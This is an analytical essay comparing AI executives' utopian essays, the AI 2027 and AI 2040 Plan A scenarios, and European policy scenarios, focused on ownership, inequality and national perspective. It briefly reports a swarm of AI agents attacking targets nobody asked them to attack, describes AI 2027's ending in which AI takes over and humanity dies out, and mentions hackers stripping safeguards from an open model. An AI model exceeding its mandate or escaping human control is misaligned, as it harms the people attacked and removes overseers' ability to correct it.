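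All three executives mention starting a company. Amodei gives it as an example of a fulfilling pursuit, and Zuckerberg predicts a more entrepreneurial economy in which a few people with agents run large businesses. This is probably the best evidence in these essays of an assumption specific to Silicon Valley rather than shared across the West. A Danish civil servant or a Texan rancher is just as Western, but would be less likely to think of a start-up when asked what people will do with their freedom.

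### Who owns the abundance

Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant", and thinks that with both, and with good governance, which he mentions only in parentheses, people could in theory have anything else. A post he wrote in September 2025 shows how abundance can replace political choices. He imagined that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough either to cure cancer or to tutor every student on Earth. If computing power were too limited to do both, somebody would have to choose, but he wrote that "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build".

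Building more is a sensible response to a shortage, but it postpones the question of who chooses during the shortage and who owns what gets built. Altman suggested that access to AI might one day count as a human right, and wanted superintelligence to be cheap and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". This is a view about access, which can be broad even when ownership is concentrated, as in the many places where electricity is cheap and widely available but one company owns the grid.

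Zuckerberg was more specific about distribution. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power through a "dynamic auction mechanism", which he said would keep prices low and direct capacity to whatever "people collectively find most valuable". But an auction measures what people are willing and able to pay, so a rich hobbyist can outbid a poor patient. Zuckerberg did not defend equating what people pay with what they value, which makes this assumption a cultural default in the strict sense, and a more consequential one than the bicycle shop.

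He also expected AI to increase employment over time. He reasoned that computing power will always be limited, so it will make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than for automating jobs that people already do. This holds only while an hour of human work costs less than the computing power that could replace it. If AI becomes cheap enough, a company can afford both the inventions and the automation.

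Amodei accepted that consequence. He wrote that people would keep working for a while because AI would do only part of most jobs, or would cost too much for some of them. In the long run, though, AI would become so capable and cheap that the present economic system would "no longer make sense". He thought a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution. He also raised the possibility of a capitalist economy of AI systems that give resources to people by some standard derived from human values, and of an economy run on "Whuffie", the reputation points in a novel by Cory Doctorow. He admitted that all of these ideas had many possible problems and that nobody had yet imagined the answer well.

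In June 2026 Amodei made more conventional suggestions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) listed capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net among Anthropic's proposals. Andreessen rejects this thinking, and wrote in his manifesto that a basic income would turn people into zoo animals for the state to farm. Zuckerberg, who is contemptuous of a "dole", is closer to Andreessen on this than to Amodei.

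Despite these differences, none of the four proposed in these texts that governments, users or employees should own the AI systems. Amodei came closest to discussing an alternative when he doubted that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the difficulty of planning an economy without market prices. He added that governments should not hand economic policy to an AI even if it could. A reader from a country where the state owns the oil company or the railways would notice that a government could own AI systems without planning the whole economy.

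### Poor countries and the democratic coalition

Amodei gave far more space to poor countries than the others did. He wrote that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer and did little for the rest, and compared income per person of about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa with $75,000 in the United States. He was most optimistic about health, where he guessed that perhaps half of the benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of its arrival.

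Amodei's "dream scenario" was growth of 20% a year across the developing world. Ten percentage points would come from better economic decisions, made with the help of "AI finance ministers and central bankers", and ten from the spread of new technology. He based the first ten on the East Asian economies that grew at about that rate in the late twentieth century. He claimed that sub-Saharan Africa could reach China's present income in five to ten years. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so this would take the full ten years even if the population did not grow. He stressed that the scenario was a goal and would not happen by default.

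The passages on consent are less careful. Amodei observed that a gene drive, an engineered change that spreads through a wild population, could wipe out malarial mosquitoes with "one or a few centralized actions" instead of a campaign to treat millions of people. He did not say who would authorize it. On economic policy, he asked how to get governments to adopt AI advisers "while respecting the principle of self-determination". He assumed that governments ought to accept the advisers, even though they could refuse.

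Amodei devoted a section to people refusing new technology, under the name "the opt-out problem". He worried that the people "least able to make good decisions" would turn down the technologies that could improve their decisions, and would end up as an underclass. He thought it wrong to force anyone, and hoped that better public understanding of science would help. He was also encouraged that people usually adopt a new technology when the choice is individual, and noted that technologies that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on "collective political decisions". He compared opting out to the anti-vaccine movement and the Luddites, and did not consider that those who refuse might sometimes be right. A community might, for example, have good reasons to keep AI out of its schools or courts.

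Amodei's world order starts from an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep the necessary equipment from its rivals. It would then use military superiority as a stick and AI's benefits as a carrot, offering the benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Its remaining rivals would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to compete. He compared the offer to "Atoms for Peace", the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

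Making the benefits of AI a reward for supporting the coalition is somewhat at odds with the passages on poverty, because a poor person's share may then depend on the foreign policy of an unelected government. Amodei did not say whether the coalition could also withhold medicines.

Amodei wrote that the strategy could at best lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead. Americans remember 1991 as the year the Soviet Union dissolved and the Cold War ended in their favour. Many Russians remember it as the start of an economic collapse, and in Somalia the state fell apart that year. Amodei argued for democracy at length, but he assumed that his readers would remember 1991 as Americans do.

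Zuckerberg also wants American leadership, and says so more bluntly. He wrote that the leading AI systems should "encode our values" and that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones get ahead. But a few pages earlier he had argued that no single system could serve everybody's values. He might reply that the value he wants to encode is letting each person choose, but some societies rank that value much lower.

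### From regulation as an obstacle to binding law

In the 2024 essay, Amodei mentioned regulation largely as something that slows good technologies. He thought the rules for clinical trials caused needless delay, and named nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators as advances that "regulations or misplaced fears" had held back. He was writing about other industries, and had already told the US Senate in 2023 that AI needed regulation. By June 2026 he was calling for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", which he compared with the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs.

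Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asked the industry to slow down for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states where they could verify it.

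In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposed stopping AI development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He kept the idea of a coalition from 2024, but now wanted it to restrain its own companies as well as its rivals.

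David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He had already told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, than make them seek approval in advance. Support for product liability extends beyond Silicon Valley. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, pointed out that the European Union had already chosen a strict form of it, with rules due to take effect on 9 December 2026.

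The charge of capture is plausible. If one lab is four months ahead of another and both must wait 75 days between models, the leader keeps its lead and has less reason to fear that a rival will suddenly overtake it. Audits also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower race. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and objected mainly to letting the industry set its own pace.

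The same rule would also hold back the leading company, which has the most to lose from waiting if its best model can speed up its own research and extend its lead. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would not need to let the government block its own training runs. Commercial interest might explain why Anthropic can accept these rules, but it does not show that Amodei's stated reasons are false.

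Of the four writers, only Andreessen, who attacks both regulation and basic income, fits the label "libertarian" well. The survey of technology founders found that their dislike of regulation set them apart from other Democrats, but Amodei now disagrees with them about regulation. Zuckerberg opposes delays and approval deadlines, but he proposes giving the government early copies of models in training and supports export controls on chips. Altman wants society to set the limits on what users can do, and his company's leaders have said that labs should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems.

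All three executives picture the benefits of AI reaching people as individual patients, users or customers, and expect companies to run the machines, but they don't share a whole ideology. Amodei would put much stronger public controls on those companies, but he has not suggested that the public should run them.

### Barkett's four moves

Barkett found that "The Intelligence Age" and *Machines of Loving Grace* share a structure of four rhetorical moves. Barkett identified the moves by close reading, with attention to what each author includes, omits and presents as inevitable.

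| Move | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption: rejecting the role of prophet and then playing it | Concedes that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", then returns to the benefits | Criticizes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts the defeat of most diseases |
| Teleological naturalization: presenting AGI as the next step in history | Lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, with the Intelligence Age to follow | Describes democracy and Enlightenment values as "where humanity was already headed" |
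| Qualified acknowledgment: admitting a risk without changing the conclusion | Answers worries about jobs by noting that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter | Sets out five limits on what intelligence can do, then makes very large forecasts anyway |
| Implicit indispensability: making the company seem necessary without advertising it | Uses "we" for humanity as a whole when describing how people came to build AI | Barely mentions Anthropic, and leaves out its rivals and revenue |

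The second move is the most convincing because Altman's grammar supports it. He summed up decades of disputed research and enormous investment in three words, "deep learning worked". The subject of that sentence is deep learning, and the people who chose to spend the money are left out, so a reader has nobody to disagree with.

It is less clear that Amodei and Altman share the self-exemption move. Amodei disclaims the role of prophet in a long preface, but Altman only admits that there will be problems, which Barkett elsewhere calls qualified acknowledgment. The other three moves have good examples from both men.

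Barkett also underrates some of Amodei's doubts. Barkett judges whether caution is real by asking whether an admission narrows the author's claims or opens up an alternative, and Amodei's essay meets that test better than Barkett allows. Amodei wrote that poor countries would not fully catch up, at least in the first years, and he declined to forecast how the economy would work once human labour lost its value. Barkett reads "eternal 1991" as a projection of permanent victory, but Amodei introduced the phrase with "could optimistically". Barkett also makes two small errors, attributing the word "quasi-religious" to Amodei, who wrote "essentially religious terms", and counting two mentions of Anthropic in an essay that has at least four.

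Barkett's strongest observation is that both essays base much of their moral case for building AI on helping the sick and the poor of the developing world, who had no part in writing the vision. Barkett adds that publics in the Global South tend to be more cautious about AI than the people who develop it, a claim that can be checked with surveys.

Amodei's essay supports the point about authorship in a way that Barkett does not mention. Amodei acknowledged the limits of his own knowledge and hoped that a group of experts in biology, economics, international relations and other fields would one day write a better version. But a health minister in Malawi or a farmers' association in Bihar might know just as much about what 20% growth would do there, and would have to live with the result.

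### Company position or culture

Two essays are too few to show how common a style of argument is. Barkett's explanation, which is based on a company's position, applies only to firms that lead in AI, stress its dangers and address policymakers. Barkett suggested examining Meta and other firms next.

In his 2026 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that the arc of civilization "has bent towards putting more power in people's hands", which presents his plan as the next step in history. He also listed serious risks, including bioterrorism and loss of control, and for nearly every one concluded that the answer was wider access to AI or faster progress. He was explicit about his company's role, calling Meta the company "primarily focused on building personal superintelligence for everyone" and warning that if the other labs led, large institutions would gain power over individuals.

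Two of the four moves also appear in Zuckerberg's letter, although Meta does not share the cautious public stance that Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2024. This suggests that a wider group uses these moves than Barkett proposed. That group could be people who sell AI, people who write manifestos, or people who learned to talk about technology in California.

Company position explains the executives' disagreements better than their backgrounds do. Windows Central described Meta in 2025 as trying to catch up with its competitors. A year later Zuckerberg opposed rules that would slow releases, defended open models, and wanted to protect distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. All three positions help a company that is behind. Amodei, whose company was ahead, wanted limits on the pace of AI. Both men may be sincere, but where they grew up and where they work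 cannot explain the difference. Amodei's background also cannot explain why his emphasis changed between 2024 and 2026, a period in which the technology changed.

Culture has more influence on the examples that come to mind. Altman ended "The Gentle Singularity" by promising "intelligence too cheap to meter", a phrase from a 1954 prediction about electricity by Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Amodei took his model for sharing AI from Atoms for Peace, which dates from the same years. Both men drew on the same hopeful period in American nuclear history, which a Japanese executive would be unlikely to cite so cheerfully. The garage, the start-up and the year 1991 also come from American memory.

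The better explanation therefore depends on the feature of the essays being explained. The executives' position accounts well for what each of them wants from the government, and probably for much of the rhetoric of inevitability. Their background is more likely to account for the lives they picture and for their habit of treating a choice as one person's to make. An essay written for a Chinese public by the head of a leading lab in Beijing or Hangzhou would help test this.

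Some of what AI labs publish about the future is in a different style. In September 2026 the philosopher Stephen Cave, known for his work on the stories people tell about AI, proposed a humbler kind of utopianism in an essay for the DeepMind Institute. This is only mild evidence against Barkett, since Cave does not run the company or have to reassure its investors. Barkett's test also applies to humility, and Amodei's preface had plenty of it. A humbler utopia has to give something up, perhaps a forecast or the assumption that anyone who declines the offer has a problem for others to solve.

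## AI 2027 and AI 2040: Plan A

Company leaders may picture private firms serving individual customers because that is their own business. If so, the AI Futures Project, a Berkeley non-profit with no AI product to sell, should picture something different, and to a large extent it does. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the future the project recommends, the American and Chinese governments track nearly every advanced chip on Earth and jointly decide how capable AI may become. Yet private companies still build the AI, American adults receive enormous cash payments, and in the epilogue people trade claims to galaxies.

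### From a forecast to a recommendation

The project's first scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast published in April 2025. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave their best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI, which they expected to change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did. According to the AI Futures Project's *Our first project*, the work took more than half a year. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also collected comments from more than 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems.

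AI 2027 tells a story in which AI agents spread in 2026, AI takes over coding in early 2027, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, follows late that year. It has two endings. In one, AI takes over and humanity dies out. In the other, the leading American company slows down in time, and a small committee of officials and executives ends up controlling a superintelligence. The public becomes rich, an uprising topples the Chinese Communist Party, and a world government forms that is called the United Nations but controlled by the United States.

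The AI Futures Project called the second ending "utopia (sort of)". Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the later scenario, called that ending an irreversible concentration of power. The team wrote it second because they wanted a more hopeful ending that started from the same premises, and they offered it as something that might happen. It is therefore poor evidence of what they want, although critics could easily read an American fantasy into it.

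Some readers noticed how few people in the story have any influence. In a comment on the announcement, a software developer from "a third world country" asked what someone without money or power was supposed to do: "Sit down and cry?"

*AI 2040* is much better evidence because it is a recommendation. It appeared in July 2026. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, on an effective altruist forum, lists six authors. Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo had worked on *AI 2027*, and Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt joined them. Scott Alexander wrote some passages but stayed off the list, partly so that he could discuss the plan freely. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he said that Kokotajlo wanted the scenario to serve as a floor, so that voters who hear a politician propose something else about AI would ask whether the politician can describe where it leads and whether the result is as good as Plan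 A.

The intended readers are American policymakers, but the form suggests a different audience. A year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements is an unusual way to address Congress. One person in the forum thread doubted that politicians know or care what "acausal trade" is (roughly, cooperation between parties who cannot communicate). In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a long survey of responses, Charlie Bullock joked about Bay Area rationalists' fondness for presenting policy proposals as postmodern fiction. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review on LessWrong, describes the plan as halfway between science fiction and a draft treaty.

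The scenario's mix of recommendations and realism makes its defaults harder to identify. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve it, complained that readers cannot easily tell which parts the authors recommend and which they included for realism. Larsen replied that one of the supplements separates the two. The most relevant parts here are those the authors could have changed without making the story less plausible.

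### Two governments and nearly every chip

"AI 2040: Plan A" forecasts superintelligence in 2030 without a deal, and describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Neither country trusts the other, so they need an agreement that works even if both would like to cheat. As Alexander explains it, they first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. Then they trace existing chips through customer records and power use. Finally, they move all the chips into data centres that both sides can inspect. "Plan A" estimates that this would account for 98.5% of the world's AI chips.

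Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time. The companies must also publish their algorithms, though not the finished models. According to an unofficial *Executive summary*, this rule, called "Total Research Transparency", is meant to let each side see the other's research and object to it.

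The two governments also control economic growth. They confine the fastest AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor, because a difference in growth rates could become a difference in military power. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by 25% a year, or about ninefold in ten years.

AI 2040: Plan A is not a libertarian programme, and people with strong libertarian instincts objected to it. The technologist Ramez Naam accepted that the plan was meant to prevent authoritarianism, but thought its proposals violated the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He called it "a recipe for authoritarianism". Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, objected to "big sacrifices of property rights" to address a danger that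 he thought nobody had described clearly enough.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was more sympathetic. He argued that supporters and detractors mainly disagree about how powerful AI will become. He would side with the detractors if AI were an ordinary technology, but would be closer to *AI 2040*'s position if he were sure of superintelligence by 2030. He also approved of the openness about research. Some of the fiercest opponents of *AI 2040* defend free markets and private computing, which counts against calling it libertarian because it comes from Berkeley.

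"AI 2040: Plan A" does not advocate stopping AI for good, either. It discusses a full shutdown, "Plan S", with some sympathy but says it would plausibly collapse within about a decade and restart the race under worse conditions. Alexander also opposes a permanent stop because he considers preventing technological progress one of the worst bets in history, since it leaves people in avoidable poverty and turns politics into a fight over fixed resources. He states this view openly, though many environmentalists would dispute it.

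### A wise America and everyone else

Alexander says that in the plot America "makes only good choices", while "all non-Americans behave naturally", which includes trying to thwart America when they have reason to. This is a sensible way to test advice, though it sounds like national vanity out of context. Plan A advises Americans, so it assumes that they follow the advice. If it also assumed a wise and generous Chinese leadership, it would depend on something that no American reader can arrange. A Chinese team could write a similar scenario with a wise Beijing and an America that behaves as it usually does.

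The stipulation therefore reflects the intended readers more than the authors' culture. By assuming that the government acts well, the authors also avoid a hard question about their own country. They write in the *Executive summary* that they expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies, but they do not explain how the government would overcome it.

*AI 2040: Plan A* gives reasons why China might agree. China's leaders also worry about disruption and loss of control, and because they are behind in AI, enforced parity would suit them better than a race. Some readers found this unconvincing. Yishan Wong, a former head of Reddit, thought that China might accept equality with America in AI but never a deal that locked in American superiority. The scenario does include some rebalancing, for example of robots. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* concedes that the discussion could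 use more Chinese perspectives, but this understates the need, since half the plan depends on Chinese consent.

Other countries have a much smaller role. In Alexander's account, the two powers eventually admit them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules and in return get data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth. He did not think their participation strictly necessary, since no other country could do much with AI, but called it a nice gesture for a utopian scenario. Yet a company in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Both governments would have bargaining power unless, as Alexander assumes, the places where the chips come from are client states on "very short leashes".

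He was giving his own opinion, and the project did not officially endorse his essay. A passage from the scenario itself, quoted in the *Executive summary*, is more revealing. The United States and China want to be sure that new data centres will not survive a breakdown of their agreement. So China builds its data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, because these hosts are least able to resist the rival power. If the agreement collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys them before they can be captured. The reverse happens in Mongolia. The scenario calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

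Canada and Mongolia receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy. Kyle Corbitt, one of the readers in the survey of responses, could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially on the grounds that their country was a soft target for the United States. "AI 2040: Plan A" explains in detail how the location would deter Beijing and Washington, but treats the agreement of the people who live there mostly as a matter of price. A Mongolian author would probably have started by asking whether Mongolia should accept the data centres at all.

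This assumption about who makes history may not come from Silicon Valley. Diplomats and generals in Washington have thought about small allies this way since the Cold War began.

### A million dollars a year

As AI takes over white-collar work, the American government introduces a "citizen's dividend". According to Alexander, it begins at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, doubling every four months on average.

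These amounts are stated in terms of what they can buy, because in the scenario AI and robots make most goods so cheaply that prices collapse and a dollar buys more every year. If prices had fallen by 90%, for instance, a payment of $160,000 would count as $1.6 million. The government also ties the dividend to computing power, the resource on which the new economy depends, so payments rise as its supply expands. The adjustment works well for food, clothes and machines. It means much less for things that robots cannot multiply, such as a house on a particular beach, because people with 64 times as much money would still bid against each other for them.

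Published figures for the dividend differ. In Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, which quotes the scenario, the dividend for every American adult starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. That is about a 22-fold increase in the first three years, a much slower rise than Alexander's. Companies fund the dividend by paying for permits to run computing power and robots.

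Benzinga reports that in the scenario, the American government pays an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults outside the United States and China, which has its own boom. The payment rises to $10,000 by 2035. That is five times the income per person that Amodei gave for sub-Saharan Africa, so it would transform many lives, but an American would receive a hundred times as much. Foreigners would also depend on the generosity of Congress, because they would own no shares in the machines and could not vote in the country that taxes the machines.

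*AI 2040* presents the dividend as a deliberate choice and defends it, with a supplement on the economics, but paying it in cash is closer to a default. In the Collective Intelligence Project's international survey, far more people wanted free public services than cash if AI took many jobs. An American is more likely to think of a cheque, and Alaska has sent its residents one from its oil wealth every year since 1982. Like the technology founders in Broockman and colleagues' survey, *AI 2040* favours generous redistribution, but it does not share their dislike of regulation.

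*AI 2040: Plan A* also keeps the AI companies in private hands, with much less argument. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that in none of the futures the team considered does the American government take over the companies. The reader pointed out that the Defense Production Act and past nationalizations offer legal precedents, that voters dislike the companies, and that the country has shown it can take drastic measures, such as banning alcohol. A government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign such a treaty with China would hardly leave the technology in private hands.

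That is a good objection, and it bears on whether commercial interest explains the omission of public ownership. The executives who left it out of their essays had companies to lose. *AI 2040* was written by people who do not, and it proposes controls that most companies would oppose, yet it also leaves the shareholders in place. Something other than the wish to sell a product must be part of the reason. It might be the writers' social circle, which includes many people from the AI companies. It might equally be an American habit, or a calculation that Washington would never listen to a plan for nationalization.

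### Better forecasts and obedient missiles

In the scenario, American politics begins to work well in the 2030s. Alexander explains that voters, politicians and journalists consult AI forecasters that can reliably show which policies will succeed. The scenario uses this to explain how a usually deadlocked country adopts one bold measure after another.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt are known for accurate forecasts, so it is not surprising that they expect forecasting to fix politics. It would help when people disagree about what a policy will do, but two people who accept the same forecast about a dam can still disagree about whose valley to flood. A trade union organizer asked to imagine a healthier democracy would probably have started with organizing. The forecasters examined their idea in a supplement supporting it, but it reflects their profession more clearly than their region.

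Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AI systems share human goals, governments hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" to an AI. The American president and the leader of China still make everyday policy, but the AI controls the nuclear weapons and refuses if someone tries to stage a coup or start a war for no reason. This is a more limited form of the handover that Teslo heard people discussing in San Francisco.

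Plan A's reason is that treaties break down and leaders sometimes start wars, so people who control weapons remain dangerous even after AI is safe. Americans will recognize the logic from their constitution, which also restrains rulers by limiting what they can order. The difference is that voters can amend a constitution and replace the judges who interpret it. Alexander expects each country either to give its AI systems its own values or to leave that to companies and individuals, after which the systems settle their conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining". A country could therefore choose its values collectively, which makes this vision less individualistic than Zuckerberg's plan of one superintelligence for each person. But a citizen who lost out in the bargaining would not know whom to complain to.

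Unlike the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, this arrangement does not require China to become a democracy. It also gives the Communist Party's leader an equal place, which someone who wanted only to spread American government would not have offered.

### Who gets the galaxies

The authors moved the distant future to an epilogue and a supplement on space. Alexander says they worried that the details of a galaxy auction would put off policymakers in Washington. In their scenario, after superintelligence arrives, AI systems and human governments distribute claims to the resources of space widely among the world's people. People may then trade these claims for other claims or for property on Earth. By one rough estimate, about 20 billion galaxies' worth of matter is within reach, or two and a half galaxies for every person alive.

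Owners would have to respect a few universal rules, such as bans on slavery and torture. The supplement suggests that every probe leaving for another star could carry a "nightwatchman" AI to stop the settlers from seizing other people's property. The name alludes to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued for a state that only enforces contracts, guards property and defends its citizens. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea and explains that such an AI is needed because news of a conquest might take millions of years to reach the nearest galaxy, too late for anyone to punish the aggressor.

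The libertarian reading fits Plan A's proposal for the world after AI is safe, and it helps to explain the contrast with the 2030s. Plan A justifies state control of chips and growth by an emergency, which is over once AI is safe. It then proposes dividing the universe into private property and letting people trade, at a time when almost anything is possible. This proposal is probably better evidence than the treaty of what Plan A treats as a normal society.

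But the idea need not be Californian. Forethought is in Oxford, and its version is less strictly libertarian than Nozick's. Its nightwatchmen would also prevent astronomical suffering and might collect taxes for public goods. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen could never exceed their task. Writers in Berkeley and Oxford read and cite each other, and a Californian economist unfamiliar with their work would be less likely to think of auctioning galaxies.

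#### Permanent inequality

In July 2026 a contributor to LessWrong objected that free trade in these claims would make present inequality permanent. Ordinary people would receive a share of space, but many would sell it to people who were already rich. The contributor compared this to post-Soviet Russia, where citizens received vouchers for state companies and often sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the economy.

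The inequality would affect how long people live. If people live as minds running on computers, usable energy determines how long they can last, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much of it as one. The owner of one galaxy would die roughly a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand, because of how much money each happened to have in the decade when AGI arrived. This assumes that the rich would use their galaxies to live longer and not for company or spectacle. Even the owner of one galaxy would still live for an unimaginably long time. The objector accepted that, and put the world of *AI 2040* among the best 5% of likely outcomes.

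A more practical part of the objection is that people who expect their wealth to be frozen when AGI arrives have a strong reason to grab as much as they can now, and to oppose any safety measure that delays them. The supplement similarly warns that people who expect to divide the future according to bargaining power will compete for position when they should be cooperating.

The objector proposed two remedies. The first is to ban people from selling their share, as many countries ban the sale of organs. The second is to allocate only the space within 1,000 light years at first and decide on each more distant shell later. Since the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, the second remedy would leave almost everything undecided.

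The authors had considered some of this. They regard massive wealth redistribution as politically unrealistic, and describe even a waiting period before people can sell as somewhat paternalistic. They also raise the possibility of distributing a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium, and of reserving a tenth for people who behaved altruistically. In the Alignment Forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of them said that most of these problems should really be left to capable AI, and that the team described particular solutions to be concrete.

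Another participant doubted that many people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to tempt them. But how tempting an offer is depends partly on the seller's income. If dividends remain as unequal as in 2035, any given price equals a hundred times as many years of income for someone receiving $10,000 a year as for an American receiving $1 million. Claims would tend to move from poor countries to rich ones, even though each sale was voluntary. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop a poor family from exchanging a galaxy for something it wants more.

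Others doubt that there will be owners at all. *On owning galaxies* attributes the expectation that company shares will one day buy moons to "a huge lack of imagination". Before *AI 2040* appeared, Alexander wrote in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that he thought it fairly likely that voters who no longer needed capitalism for growth would tax the great fortunes until inequality disappeared. So this community debates whether property will persist. The fear of where property leads also appears outside the community, in a Liu Cixin story in which one person ends up owning an entire planet.

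#### Autocrats and believers

A contributor to an effective altruist forum had the opposite worry, that the plan would spread power too widely. If China receives a share of space and may do as it likes there, a dictator could rule over as many as 10^52 future people, with no prospect of an end. AI 2040 argues for including China because the realistic alternative is a race, which could end in rule by a single government or company, or in human extinction. The bans on slavery and torture would also apply in a dictator's galaxies, but they would not give people there a vote, or a way to leave unless a right of exit is added.

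The two critics want different things, but both think that an owner, whether a billionaire or a state, should have less freedom to do what the rules permit.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of the scenario, one reader noted that about a quarter of humanity is Muslim and that many others are religious fundamentalists, and was reluctant to hand these people large parts of the universe. Another defended equal shares as "principled liberalism", arguing that live-and-let-live had ended Europe's religious wars and worked better than most other deals. The defender also expected dogmatic settlers to change their beliefs within a few centuries. A third reader replied that a believer could instruct an AI to keep the family faithful. They disagreed about the size of the danger, but both sides treated lasting religious belief as a drawback, an assumption that needs no explanation in a community where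 most people have no religion.

AI 2040: Plan A gives a religious believer the same claim as anyone else. Some of its readers would treat the devout worse than liberal property rights do, but its authors are not responsible for those readers.

### What the authors argued for

The table sorts the main features of the scenario by whether the authors, or Alexander on their behalf, gave reasons and considered alternatives.

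| Feature | Reasons and alternatives | Choice or default |
|---|---|---|
| Government control of chips | Long case based on the risks of a race; several rival plans considered | Choice |
| Very rapid growth | Delay has costs, and treaties do not last; a full shutdown considered | Choice |
| AI control of weapons | Protection against coups and wars | Choice |
| A citizen's dividend | Response to the loss of work | Choice, though cash is closer to a default |
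| Little say for other countries | Compensation offered; Alexander thinks they can do little | Mostly default |
| Private ownership of AI companies | A reader found no scenario of government takeover | Mostly default |
| Tradable claims in space | Waiting periods and staged distribution considered | Choice, but within a system of private property |

AI 2027 and AI 2040: Plan A argue most thoroughly about AI itself, the subject their writers know best. Their default assumptions are mainly about political economy, specifically who owns companies and which countries matter. Individualism appears in the dividend and the distribution of space, but it is weaker than in Zuckerberg's letter because governments make the most important decisions until 2040.

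### The view from Brussels and London

Scenarios from European policy circles help show which of these features are Western. *The future of AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, presents five scenarios based on whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many competitors control it. Each scenario has two endings. The scenarios are meant to help officials find policies that would hold up in several futures, so CFG did not have to choose the future it would like.

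To build the scenarios, CFG consulted experts and used morphological analysis, a method in which researchers list the main uncertainties and the possible values of each, then look for combinations that make sense together. The scenarios include rapid takeoff driven by AI that improves itself. The expectation of an intelligence explosion has therefore spread well beyond California, perhaps because people elsewhere have seen the same evidence. CFG's sources for trends in AI included the American research group Epoch AI and Stanford's AI Index.

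In a scenario called "Plateau", developers run short of good data and AI stops improving much. Investment in the United States dries up, Europe "seizes the moment", and one EU country's best AI company almost catches up with the leading American and Chinese companies. People run small models on their own phones, and developers adapt them to local languages and communities. Europeans argue over dinner about whether automation improves life or just speeds up consumerism, and officials ask how the data centres fit their targets for cutting carbon emissions.

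In the happier ending, "A bright winter", the slow pace gives people time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is a useful and widely shared tool. In the other ending, hackers strip the safeguards from a powerful open model and attack businesses and town halls everywhere. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency gain new powers in response.

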